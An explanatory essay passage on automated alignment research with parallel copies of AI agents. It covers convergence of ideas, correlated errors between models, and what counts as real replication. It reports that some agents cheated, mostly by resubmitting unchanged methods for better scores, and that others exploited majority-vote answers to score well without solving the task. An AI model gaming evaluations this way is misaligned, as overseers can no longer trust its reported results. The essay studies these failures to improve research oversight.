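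### Keeping parallel agents apart

Alignment researchers have run similar experiments within one team. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one as supervisor. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after tuning four known methods for seven days.

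In one condition of Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies started without directions and soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In the other, each copy received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. All nine could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. The directed copies improved faster and reached a score of 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The undirected copies still reached almost three times the human score, so duplication slowed them but did not make their work useless.

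Wen and colleagues tracked the convergence with Shannon entropy. They had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$ at that moment. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and three on combining models, the entropy is 0.92, and if all nine work on the same thing, it is zero. An investigator could apply the same measure to human projects month by month, to see when a field begins to crowd.

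Other ways of separating the agents worked less well. When the researchers asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool itself was skewed towards self-training. Sharing worked best when each agent could browse a local copy of everyone's findings, because keyword searches missed results that an agent didn't know to look for.

Chen and colleagues later found less benefit from separation. They had teams of five agents, all copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.8, work on fixing ten alignment failures such as flattery and deception. The agents read a shared literature survey and posted every result to a forum and a leaderboard, so that they could extend each other's code instead of rewriting it. Their methods were still very similar. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same broad type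 of training. Teams with more varied ideas did not score higher, and giving the five agents different human-written directions didn't help.

The studies differ in model, task and preparation, so it isn't clear why separation helped only in the first. Some of the convergence in the second may have been sensible, because the agents followed methods that already dominated the literature and sometimes switched when another method did better. Removing the forum lowered the share of possible improvement the agents achieved on flattery from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each version ran only once.

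Both set-ups keep records that human teams rarely keep. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results, and the system then froze the text. Wen and colleagues point out that later researchers can search their agents' logs, which also record dead ends. These records would supply much of what Karl and colleagues want, provided the laboratories release the logs.

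### Can copies of one model replicate each other?

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research from AI agents may be more correlated than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, someone who treats the results as independent will be too confident when combining them into an overall judgement that a model is safe.

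Measurements on simpler tasks support the concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

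If $n$ equally good forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred are worth 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1, and a hundred are worth 4.8. Those figures are for models from different companies, so copies of a single model would probably do no better. Forecasting isn't research, though, and errors in code or proofs may be less correlated.

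There is some evidence that different AI systems find different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so the systems also shared a weakness. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when results are pooled.

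Giving copies different starting points can lead them down different paths. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes agents that search for answers in parallel but open with nearly identical queries, find overlapping evidence and fail together. Generating a larger pool of queries and choosing a varied subset before any agent started improved results by five to seven percentage points on questions that require several steps. However, varied starting points can't remove a mistaken belief that every copy learned in training.

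Copies therefore help catch accidents, such as a lucky random seed, a slip in one run or a bug that only one agent wrote. This works only if researchers count every run. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. Such runs might look like repeated tests in a log, but keeping only the best one makes the result less reliable.

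Copies are much weaker evidence against an error in the reasoning or measure they share. In Wen's study, agents discovered that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, which let them score well without solving the research problem. Another copy scored the same way could have confirmed the high score. Tests on new material were more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the second best worked on maths but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was within the noise.

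A duplication study should count all the agents that one team runs as a single team. When separate teams use the same model, the investigator should keep the pair as a concurrent duplicate, record the model's name, and treat the agreement between their results as only partly independent. A stronger replication would use a model from another developer and new code written from the claim alone, with people choosing the test. The bounds that an Anthropic model proved in 2026 on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function have this kind of support because, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a separate proof by a different method later reached the same figures.
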